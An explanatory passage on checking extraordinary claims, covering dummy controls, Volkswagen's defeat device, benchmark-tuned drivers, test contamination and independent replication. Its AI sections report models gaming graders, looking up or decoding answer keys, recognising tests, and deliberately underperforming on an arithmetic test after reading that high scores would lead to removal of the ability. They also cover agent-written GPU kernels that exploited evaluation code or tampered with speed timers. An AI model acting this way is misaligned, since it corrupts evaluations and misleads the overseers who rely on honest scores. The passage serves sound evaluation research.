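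Such numbers are easy to factor with a square root. If the factors are x − d and x + d, their product is x² − d², so adding d² gives a perfect square. For example, 667 + 9 = 676, which is 26², so the factors of 667 are 26 − 3 and 26 + 3, or 23 and 29. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, that factored all ten numbers. They ran it on an emulator and calculated that the real machine would need about 16.5 seconds to factor each one.

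An abacus was used to factor 15, 21 and 35. A dog named Scribble barked three times, giving a factor of both 15 and 21, and then five times, giving a factor of 35. A quantum experiment in 2019 had failed to factor 35.

The paper's proposed criteria for future claims are serious:

- Each factor is a prime of 64 or 128 bits.
- The factors are far apart, and their binary digits are a random, even mix of zeros and ones.
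- No ordinary computer first turns the number into a different, easier problem.
- A third party generates the factors, multiplies them and throws them away, so the experimenters don't know them.
- The machine factors ten different numbers.

The fourth criterion is a form of blinding, but a dishonest team could get around it. Gutmann and Neuhaus acknowledge that even a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, can factor numbers of this size. An observer would have to check that the team didn't factor the number on an ordinary computer and feed the answer to the quantum machine. The third criterion also needs careful wording, because quantum computers will always need ordinary ones to help design their circuits. Smolin and colleagues accept that help as long as it doesn't use the answer.

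Gutmann and Neuhaus gave a quicker check for compiled circuits in a conference talk in October 2025. Shor's method needs about 2 + 1.5 × log₂ N qubits to factor N, or 3,074 for a 2,048-bit number. A team that used far fewer probably simplified the problem, although better methods may lower the requirement somewhat.

Physicists can reasonably defend the small experiments as tests of hardware. Smolin and colleagues themselves call them "technology demonstrations" that show control over a few qubits. The team that factored 21 added noise on purpose, and the pattern in its data faded, as it should if quantum effects had produced it. A penny would have shown no such change. Gutmann and Neuhaus point out that the teams behind 15, 21 and 35 never claimed records and that the media added those claims. The dog demonstration therefore rebuts what the media read into the experiments rather than the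 physics.

### Dummies for AI

Someone demonstrating a chatbot can easily cue it, as von Osten cued his horse. She knows the answer, so she asks the model to check its work when it is wrong and moves on when it is right. The remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the answers type in the questions and follow a fixed rule for follow-ups, and to have someone else mark the replies.

A dummy control for an AI system usually removes something the system supposedly needs. For a model that answers questions about pictures, a tester can remove the pictures. In 2017 Yash Goyal and colleagues showed how much of a popular benchmark a model could get right without looking at the photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" to 87 percent of those that began "Do you see a". They made the answers harder to guess by pairing each question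 with two similar photographs that had different answers.

The problem came back with larger models. In 2024 Lin Chen and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro without images on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that come with images. It still got 42.9 percent right. Some questions could be answered from their text alone, and others may have been in the model's training data. A score of, say, 50 percent with the images would therefore be much weaker evidence that Gemini Pro could interpret images than it looked, although the result doesn't rule out that ability.

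The weakness can also be in the judge. Developers often have one language model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Also in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues entered a "null model" in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each answer with one from a strong model. The null model gave the same reply to every question, and its win rate was 86.5 percent after the benchmark adjusted for answer length.

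The reply contained no answers, but the researchers had designed it to confuse the judge about which text to grade. A constant reply such as "I don't know" would not have done nearly as well. The result therefore showed that a cheat could win, but it did not show that the honest models on the leaderboard lacked real ability. A benchmark's organisers can look for this weakness by entering a few constant replies and reading the winning answers.

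Regulators have applied a similar standard to AI detection products. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent on general writing, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing if half the texts come from an AI.

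An earlier case concerned Evolv, whose walk-through scanners supposedly used AI to find weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a school stabbing, and had flagged laptops and water bottles. Evolv's scanners had working sensors, unlike the GT200, so outperforming a coin flip is too easy a test. A more useful test would compare them with an ordinary metal detector on the same people carrying the same bags.

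The rule for any AI claim is to find the simplest system that would give the same result and try it on the same tasks. For example, if one visitor in 1,000 carries a weapon, an empty door frame that never sounds an alarm is right 99.9 percent of the time. A frame that always sounds an alarm catches every weapon, but it also stops every harmless visitor. A seller of weapon scanners therefore has to report both the share of weapons found and the share of harmless visitors stopped, since no dummy does well on both.

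| Claim | Simple system to try |
|---|---|
| A model understands images | The same model with the images removed or swapped |
| A tool detects AI-written text | A coin, or a program that always answers "human" |
| A team of AI agents beats a single one | One agent with the same total budget |
| An AI system forecasts sales | Last year's figures |

If a dummy does as well as the system, the task was a poor test. The system may still be capable, so the next step is to find a harder task. The choice of dummy also matters, because a seller can pick a weak one. A sales forecasting model that easily beats a coin flip may still do worse than copying last year's figures.

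## Products tuned to the test or able to recognise it

A test that no dummy could pass can still mislead if the maker knows what is coming. The maker can tune the product to known test material, or build it to detect a test and behave differently during it. New questions expose a product tuned to the old ones, but they may not expose one that detects tests, because the new test can be just as recognisable.

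### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators used to measure a car's exhaust almost entirely in the laboratory. The car stood with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The main schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. It is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but publishing it also lets a carmaker program its cars to recognise the test.

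*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains how Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test, based on a study of the software in their engine computers. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that most ordinary trips qualified too. The software then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. Later versions stored up to seven pairs of curves, each pair giving the least and greatest distance a car could have covered at every moment of a test. While the car stayed between at least one pair of curves, the full pollution controls could remain on. Once it had gone outside all of them, the software switched to its settings for ordinary driving.

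Those settings let out more nitrogen oxides, harmful gases that diesel engines produce in large amounts. Volkswagen gained because recirculating exhaust gas to reduce nitrogen oxides creates more soot, which clogs the car's particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

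In 2014 Volkswagen improved its cars' detection of emissions tests. According to a Justice Department account excerpted on DieselNet, engineers blamed hardware failures on cars staying in test mode too long. They made the cars start in "street mode" and switch to test mode when they detected a test. They also added a check of the steering wheel, since a car tested on rollers doesn't need steering. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in software dated December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating.

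The investigation began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the project at about $69,387. The engineers fitted each car with a portable gas analyser connected to the exhaust pipe and drove five routes, including a motorway into Los Angeles, the centres of three Californian cities and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

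*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identified the cars only as A, B and C. West Virginia University later confirmed that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens (WVU Today, 2015).

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
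| B (Volkswagen) | About two-fifths of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another make) | Not part of the laboratory comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The innocent explanations for the high emissions were weak. The team had compared its portable analyser with laboratory instruments, and none of the cars reported a fault. The equipment and two people made the Volkswagens about 10 percent heavier than in the laboratory, but car C carried more than 500 kilograms and still mostly met the limit. The engines were warm at the start, which should have reduced emissions. On the long drive, car B averaged about six times the limit but met it on flat stretches of motorway at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a road test on one easy route could have missed the problem.

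Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and confined their conclusions to the three cars. After more testing and pressure from regulators, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used a "defeat device", the legal term for such software. The device affected nearly half a million cars in the US, according to Yacobucci (2015) in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, and more than 11 million worldwide, according to Fortune (2016). In normal use, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board (*EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The Justice Department later announced that Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty to charges that included destroying documents.

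Laboratory testing had missed this for years because the cars were clean in the laboratory. Better instruments or more repeats would have given the same result. US rules required some road testing of heavy lorries but none of cars. On 25 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to carmakers that it would add tests under conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that these would include road tests.

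A laboratory can also catch a defeat device by changing the test routine. ICCT (2019) describes two vehicles whose emissions rose sharply after small changes in ambient temperature. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a simpler device that cleaned the exhaust catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European test lasted under 20 minutes, so a long enough test would have revealed the change. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test, and this device arguably could not, since it only measured how long the engine had been running.

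High emissions on the road don't prove that a car recognises tests. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to a University of Michigan article. Many makers openly reduced emission controls in some conditions and claimed a legal exemption for protecting the engine. Road tests can measure the gap between road and laboratory emissions, but investigators usually need the software or the engineers' records to explain it.

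### Graphics drivers and a compiler

Computer makers have tuned products to tests too. In 2003 many buyers chose graphics cards by their scores in 3DMark03, a program from the Finnish company Futuremark that displayed scenes from imaginary games. The camera followed the same path in every run. Nvidia's driver, the software that controls its cards, contained instructions that applied only to these scenes. For example, it skipped drawing parts of a scene that the camera would never show.

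Journalists discovered this with a developers' version of the program that let them steer the camera. When they moved it off the usual path, parts of the background were missing or smeared. Futuremark then changed its program so that the driver no longer recognised it, and the score of Nvidia's best card fell from 5,806 to 4,679, which means the special treatment had raised it by 24 percent. The score of a card from its rival ATI fell by about 2 percent.

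Futuremark first called this cheating. Ten days later, in a joint statement with Nvidia, it called the same driver design an "application specific optimization". Makers do adjust drivers for popular games, and players benefit, so the softer phrase has some basis. But this change didn't help players, because nobody plays a benchmark and the missing background would have ruined a real game.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes processor benchmarks, requires an optimisation to help a wider class of programs than the benchmark itself. In February 2024 SPEC ruled that some versions of an Intel compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the processor, broke this rule. The compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one of the test programs. SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published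 results and stopped accepting new ones that relied on this optimisation.

The processors had run the code as fast as reported, but the results were misleading about how fast other software would run. SPEC could establish this because a compiler's output can be inspected. It is much harder to find the part of an AI model that holds a memorised answer.

### Contaminated questions

AI developers can tune a model to a test without meaning to. They train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. If test questions or answers end up in the training data, the test is contaminated. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

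The developer can search its training data for the test questions, though a search for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. For example, if a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, it was almost certainly trained on the benchmark file. This result doesn't show how much that training raised the model's score.

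Testers estimate the gain by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They hired people to write about 1,200 similar problems without help from a language model. To check that the new set was no harder, they gave both sets to human solvers, who did about equally well on each. They also asked people to pick out one new problem mixed with four old ones, and people succeeded about 22 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

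Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families lost points at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. But the leading models of the time lost little or nothing, so their arithmetic was not just recall.

When human solvers aren't available, a model that finished training before the old questions were published can serve as the comparison:

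estimated inflation = (old score − new score) − (the same difference for the comparison model)

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on the old questions and 74 percent on the new ones, while the comparison model scores 70 and 68. The comparison model's drop suggests the new questions are slightly harder, so the estimated inflation is 6 − 2 = 4 points. With 1,000 questions in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the true inflation could easily be zero. Small contamination effects are hard to measure this way, although large ones show up quickly.

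### Who had seen FrontierMath

A developer can get access to a benchmark even if it isn't on the internet. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that could take specialist mathematicians hours or days to solve. The best models solved under 2 percent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent, and Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the work.

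OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. In January 2025 a LessWrong forum user reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

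Epoch then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them as a held-out set, meaning test material the developer does not get before its system is final. This protects against memorised solutions, but less so if the developer has the problem statements, because its staff could solve some of them or collect training material on the same topics. Even if the developer promises not to train on the problems, it could still use them to choose between versions of a model.

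The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That model was a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had used more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had grown from 180 to 290, so the gap does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

A later result is better evidence about memorisation. Epoch had added a harder tier of problems and kept 20 of them entirely from OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern. The hidden problems may be easier, but the result gives no reason to doubt this model's ability. It can't show how OpenAI produced the o3 score more than a year earlier.

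### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software. A model gets a description of each fault and the unrepaired code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by paying engineers to remove bad problems from an older one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

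One reason was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes it had not requested. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, an honest score could not exceed about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

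The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used one model to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised. All three could reproduce details of some problems or repairs. Google's model reproduced one repair from memory when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced an option the tests required.

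OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model had gained, and flaws in the tests also lowered scores. A score of 80 percent could overstate one model's skill and understate another's. OpenAI had some interest in the outcome, since a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, held the record. But it also published evidence against its own model, and anyone could check its examples. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

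### Agents that take a shortcut

An AI agent with a web browser or a command line can find the answer during the test, even if it never saw it in training. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this solution contamination. They use the term grader gaming for cases where the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. CAISI counts both as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because either one makes the score a poor measure of the skill.

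CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for examples. As NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains, there were too many logs to read by hand, so AI reviewers looked for known kinds of cheating. People then confirmed the successful cases. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes what they found:

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of logs in which it succeeded |
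|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a later version of the code, with the repair in it | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switching off a failing check, or writing code that suits only the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, on known security flaws | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

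These are minimum figures, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages, and rates differed between models. All five cases in the third row came from OpenAI's o4-mini and made up 1 percent of its tasks. Most attempts to cheat failed. For example, every model tried to guess an answer on Cybench at least once, and none succeeded.

Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST's *Background* reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked the website hosting many of them. Scale AI's own paper gives that figure only for the questions whose answers the models had found, about 3 percent of the total. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic wrote coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Models could pass only by taking a shortcut, so the pass rate measured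 how often they cheated. Some leading models cheated in more than half the cases, and more capable models generally did so more often.

CAISI recommends reading transcripts, closing loopholes and stating the rules in the prompt. All three are practical and belong in any serious agent test. They also make the test fairer, since a loophole puts models that do the task as intended at a disadvantage.

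### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a model can develop this ability without anyone programming it to detect tests. Models learn from text that includes benchmarks and articles about AI testing, and test scenarios often look artificial.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models recognise tests. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each one was to be a test. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on agent tasks than on chats. The study showed that models could recognise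 tests when asked, but not that they did so unasked or that recognising a test changed their behaviour.

Another method is to count how often a model says, without being asked, that it may be in a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported such remarks in about 13 percent of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests. The testing group Apollo Research found them in 58 percent of its own scenarios, compared with 22 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic and Apollo used different scenarios, so the gap between 13 and 58 percent is little evidence about the model itself. Both figures also exclude cases where the model recognised a test but didn't say so.

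Experiments have shown that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained models to take fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3, but the trained models also more often mentioned being tested. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if they added the idea of a test and more common if they removed it, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals it associated with test recognition in Sonnet 4.5, bad behaviour increased in some cases but generally remained no more common than in earlier models.

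In early 2026, Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found no serious new misbehaviour, but the model's responses referred to being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. That March, Anthropic described two cases in which the same model failed to find an answer on the web, treated the question as a possible benchmark item, identified the benchmark, and found and decoded the answer key. These cases and nine simpler leaks affected 11 of 1,266 questions, and correcting for them lowered the score by about a quarter of a percentage point.

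A model that recognises a test can also appear less capable than it is. In an Apollo experiment from December 2024, models took an arithmetic test after reading a document. In one version, the document said that a model scoring above 50 percent would have its arithmetic ability removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99 percent without that threat and 34 percent with it. A tester who saw only the second score would have concluded that the model was bad at multiplication. Models can also refuse questions that look like tests of dangerous knowledge, and a scoring program may count those refusals as a lack of knowledge.

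Testers can look for hidden ability by giving a model a little training on correct answers. In a 2025 exercise organised by the UK AI Security Institute, one team made some models underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them. But training the underperforming models on even one correct worked example recovered their full ability. The same training also improved some models that had not been made to underperform, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

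### How far each remedy carries over

Hidden questions work well against memorisation, but they become less reliable once they have been used on a closed model. The tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so the developer could have a copy after the first run. The copy wouldn't include the answers, and a contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but outsiders can't easily check compliance. Even questions that never leak lose some value if a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Hiding the questions also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it.

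Testers do not need to trust the developer if they use fresh questions, written after the model was finished. New mathematics competitions and newly reported software faults are easy sources of such questions. Testers still need to check how difficult the questions are and whether they closely resemble old ones. Each set stops being fresh once it has been used, and an agent with web access can find the answers as soon as somebody posts them.

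Changing the test conditions exposed the graphics driver and can expose a defeat device. Testers can check for memorisation in a similar way, by changing the names and numbers in a question without making it harder. To check for evaluation awareness, they can run the same task with and without the details that suggest a test and compare the model's behaviour. A large difference is good evidence of a problem. If there is no difference, the model may behave consistently, but it may also have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

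Contag and colleagues could also read the cars' software. Their program found possible defeat devices in 406 of the 926 software files it searched. An AI model doesn't contain a readable line of code that recognises a test, such as one comparing distance with time. Researchers can measure and alter some of a model's internal signals, as Anthropic did, but they can't yet search a model for every way it might recognise a test.

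Road measurement was the strongest remedy for cars, and it is the hardest to copy for AI. The West Virginia engineers put about 300 kilograms of equipment and people into each Volkswagen and attached a gas analyser to its exhaust. The engine computer had no sensor that could identify the equipment, and its few inputs, such as speed and temperature, took their ordinary values on a real road. A language model, however, takes in the whole situation, including the request, the files, the dates and the replies from its tools, so it can use anything the tester invents as evidence of a test. For example, a simulated company with three employees and no old emails may look artificial to the model.

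Testers can make tests more realistic by using real material. In December 2025 OpenAI described replaying ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the next reply. Models were much less likely to take these for tests than specially written scenarios. The method suits chats better than agents, because an agent may take an action that wasn't taken in the original, and the recording then contains no response to it. Real conditions are too dangerous for some tests, such as whether a model would sabotage a power station it controlled.

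Evaluators can instead check a sample of the model's actual work after release. This removes the artificial test that a model could recognise, but reviewers need access to private data and often have no answer key. Detecting rare failures also requires very large samples. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore have up to about 300 serious failures daily.

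## Independent replication

In a replication, an independent team tries to obtain a claimed result for itself. Unlike watching a demonstration, this can reveal whether the result depended on the people or place that first produced it. If the real cause was a hidden helper, a faulty thermometer or an invented graph, the second laboratory will usually lack it.

A team trying to replicate a result needs instructions, materials, time and skill. Skill is the hardest to pass on. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser. He found that no team had succeeded using written instructions alone. Every successful team had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, and some teams failed even with that contact. Their failures were not evidence that the laser was fake, since it worked in other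 laboratories.

### Cold fusion, Schön and LK-99

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a glass cell. They had run a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Their palladium electrode absorbed the deuterium, and the cell supposedly gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Laboratories around the world began building similar cells within days, some working from news reports because Fleischmann and Pons had released few details.

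The early confirmations did not last. A Georgia Tech team reported detecting neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector had responded to heat. By 1 May, a Caltech group under Nathan Lewis had tried many versions of the experiment and found neither extra heat nor radiation. In November, a US Department of Energy panel called the evidence unpersuasive. Advocates replied that the failed cells had used the wrong palladium or had not absorbed enough deuterium.

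Google funded a new investigation of cold fusion from 2015, with about 30 researchers and $10 million. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), Berlinguette and colleagues reported no sign of the effect. But they found it very hard to get as much deuterium into palladium as advocates consider necessary, so they could not rule out every version of the claim.

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, reported a series of breakthroughs beginning in 2000, including transistors made from a single layer of molecules. In 2001 he averaged a paper every eight days. Other laboratories spent months trying to reproduce his results and failed. Many of the experiments depended on an insulating coating Schön said he had applied with a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. His rivals tended to assume he was better at making the coating.

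In the spring of 2002 the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed identical random noise in graphs that Schön had presented as coming from different experiments. Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. That September the committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it had examined. Schön had reused data and drawn some curves from mathematical formulas. He had kept no proper notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data, and no working devices were left to test. Bell Labs fired him. Single-molecule transistors were possible, however. McEuen's group published one in 2002, though it worked differently from Schön's and only at very low temperatures.

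On 22 July 2023 a team in South Korea posted two papers on LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. The team reported that it was a superconductor, meaning it had no electrical resistance, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures above the boiling point of water. All superconductors known until then needed extreme cold or enormous pressure. The evidence included a sudden drop in resistance near 105°C and a video of a fragment partly floating above a magnet. The recipe used cheap ingredients and an ordinary furnace, and took a few days.

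Chemists soon pointed out that copper sulfide, an impurity the recipe produces, changes its structure at almost the same temperature at which LK-99's resistance had dropped. A team in Beijing measured copper sulfide alone and saw a similar drop. Another Chinese group found that its LK-99 fragments half-floated because they were magnetic in the same way as iron, though weakly. In mid-August a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 without the sulfide. The crystals were transparent, purple and excellent insulators.

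| Claim | How easy it was to try | Time to a broad verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | Simple equipment, but an incomplete recipe and weeks of waiting | About two months for most physicists, eight for the official panel | Rejected, though a few researchers still pursue it |
| Schön's transistors | Difficult, and dependent on one coating | More than two years | Fraud established |
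| LK-99 | Cheap, with a recipe that took days | Under four weeks | Honest mistake, with the causes identified |

A recipe that is quick to follow also helps other laboratories confirm true claims. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported superconductivity in a ceramic at a record-high temperature. A Tokyo laboratory confirmed the result before the end of the year, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 1987.

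### The experimenters' regress

When a replication fails, the claimant can blame the replicator's skill, and the replicator can answer that there was nothing to find. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. The regress caused no trouble with the TEA laser, because everyone agreed that a laser worked if it could burn through concrete. But Collins also studied the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed from 1969 to have detected gravitational waves with large metal cylinders. Other groups built detectors and saw nothing. They couldn't tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether it should be seeing waves, and they needed a good detector to find that out.

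In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that experiments alone could not break this circle. The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin disagreed, pointing out that Weber's critics had fed artificial pulses into their detectors and shown that the detectors could pick them up. Collins replied that this test assumes real waves resemble the artificial pulses. Franklin's case seems stronger in practice, since a detector that misses a known signal is a poor one. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, but these were far too faint for Weber's cylinders to pick up.

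The cold fusion dispute began this way. Lewis argued that an unstirred cell could have hot spots that made thermometer readings wrong. Fleischmann replied with a film of bubbles in a cell mixing dye through the liquid within seconds. The critics then turned to evidence that did not depend on anyone's skill with palladium. Ordinary deuterium fusion producing one watt of heat should release about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill people working beside the cell. Physicists at MIT also showed that the gamma rays in the Utah data formed a peak of the wrong shape. Some advocates still proposed an unknown kind of fusion without radiation, which is why the dispute never closed completely.

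Schön's critics avoided the experimenter's regress by examining his data. They found the same random noise in results from different experiments, which an experimenter's skill could not explain. The LK-99 replicators reproduced what the Korean team had seen and then produced the same effects without a superconductor, so nobody could dismiss their findings by saying they had made the material badly.

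### Three levels of AI replication

Replicating an AI result can mean three different things.

| Level | Who can do it | What it tests | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a released model or program | Anyone with suitable computers | Whether the published files give the published results | Missing settings or test code |
| Repeating an evaluation through a paid service | Anyone who can pay | Whether the model on offer performs as claimed | Withdrawn versions, unannounced changes, cost |
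| Retraining from scratch | A few large companies, or smaller teams for small models | Whether the described method produces the ability | Secret data and methods, very high cost |

The easiest form of replication is to rerun the released model. Within days of Reflection 70B's release, independent testers did this and got lower benchmark scores than its developer had claimed. Rerunning a model shows how the released weights perform, but not how the developer produced them.

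Outsiders can test a closed model only through the developer's service, which the developer can withdraw. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had relied on. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept it available to them. If the old version is gone, a replicator can test only its successor, and a different score could mean either that the original result was wrong or that the model changed.

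Almost no one can retrain a leading model. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the company has published neither its data nor its full method. Smaller replications can still test an idea. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how rewarding correct answers had taught a model to reason at length. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported reproducing the effect for about $30 in a small model playing a number game. Their result supported DeepSeek's method but did not verify the scores it had reported.

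Random variation complicates all three levels. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance, on each attempt, of answering each of a test's 30 questions correctly. Its score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30), or about 9 percentage points, so two honestly reported runs would differ by ten points or more about half the time. Most models are more consistent than this on individual questions, but a single rerun of a short test is still weak evidence. Averaging 16 runs in this example would cut the standard deviation to about 2 points.

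### Sakana's GPU code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that perform calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article on the website Hackster, reports the company's main claim, a speedup over PyTorch, a standard library for AI software. Sakana AI also reported that the system could translate more than 90 percent of PyTorch operations into kernels, and that about 75 percent ran faster than the original.

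Sakana had released the kernels, so anyone with the right GPU could time them. One user of the social network X ran a kernel listed as about 150 times faster and found it about three times slower. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, recounted the discovery four days after the announcement. Sakana admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers. A program can do this if, for example, its output is assigned memory that still holds the reference answer. The company apologised and promised to revise the paper.

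The company published its follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in September. The researchers ran a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. After they removed the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. The team also built a stricter benchmark that runs each kernel on varied inputs. On that benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

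By May 2026, AI could write fast GPU code. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that a University of Washington team won awards in three categories at a contest that month, including one first place, with kernels in which no human had written or edited a line. The organisers judged both correctness and speed. Cheating was still common, though. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU benchmark, rejected 589 agent-written kernels, or 14.5 percent of all submissions. The most common trick was to calculate with less precision than the task required, and 134 kernels tampered with the functions that measured their speed.

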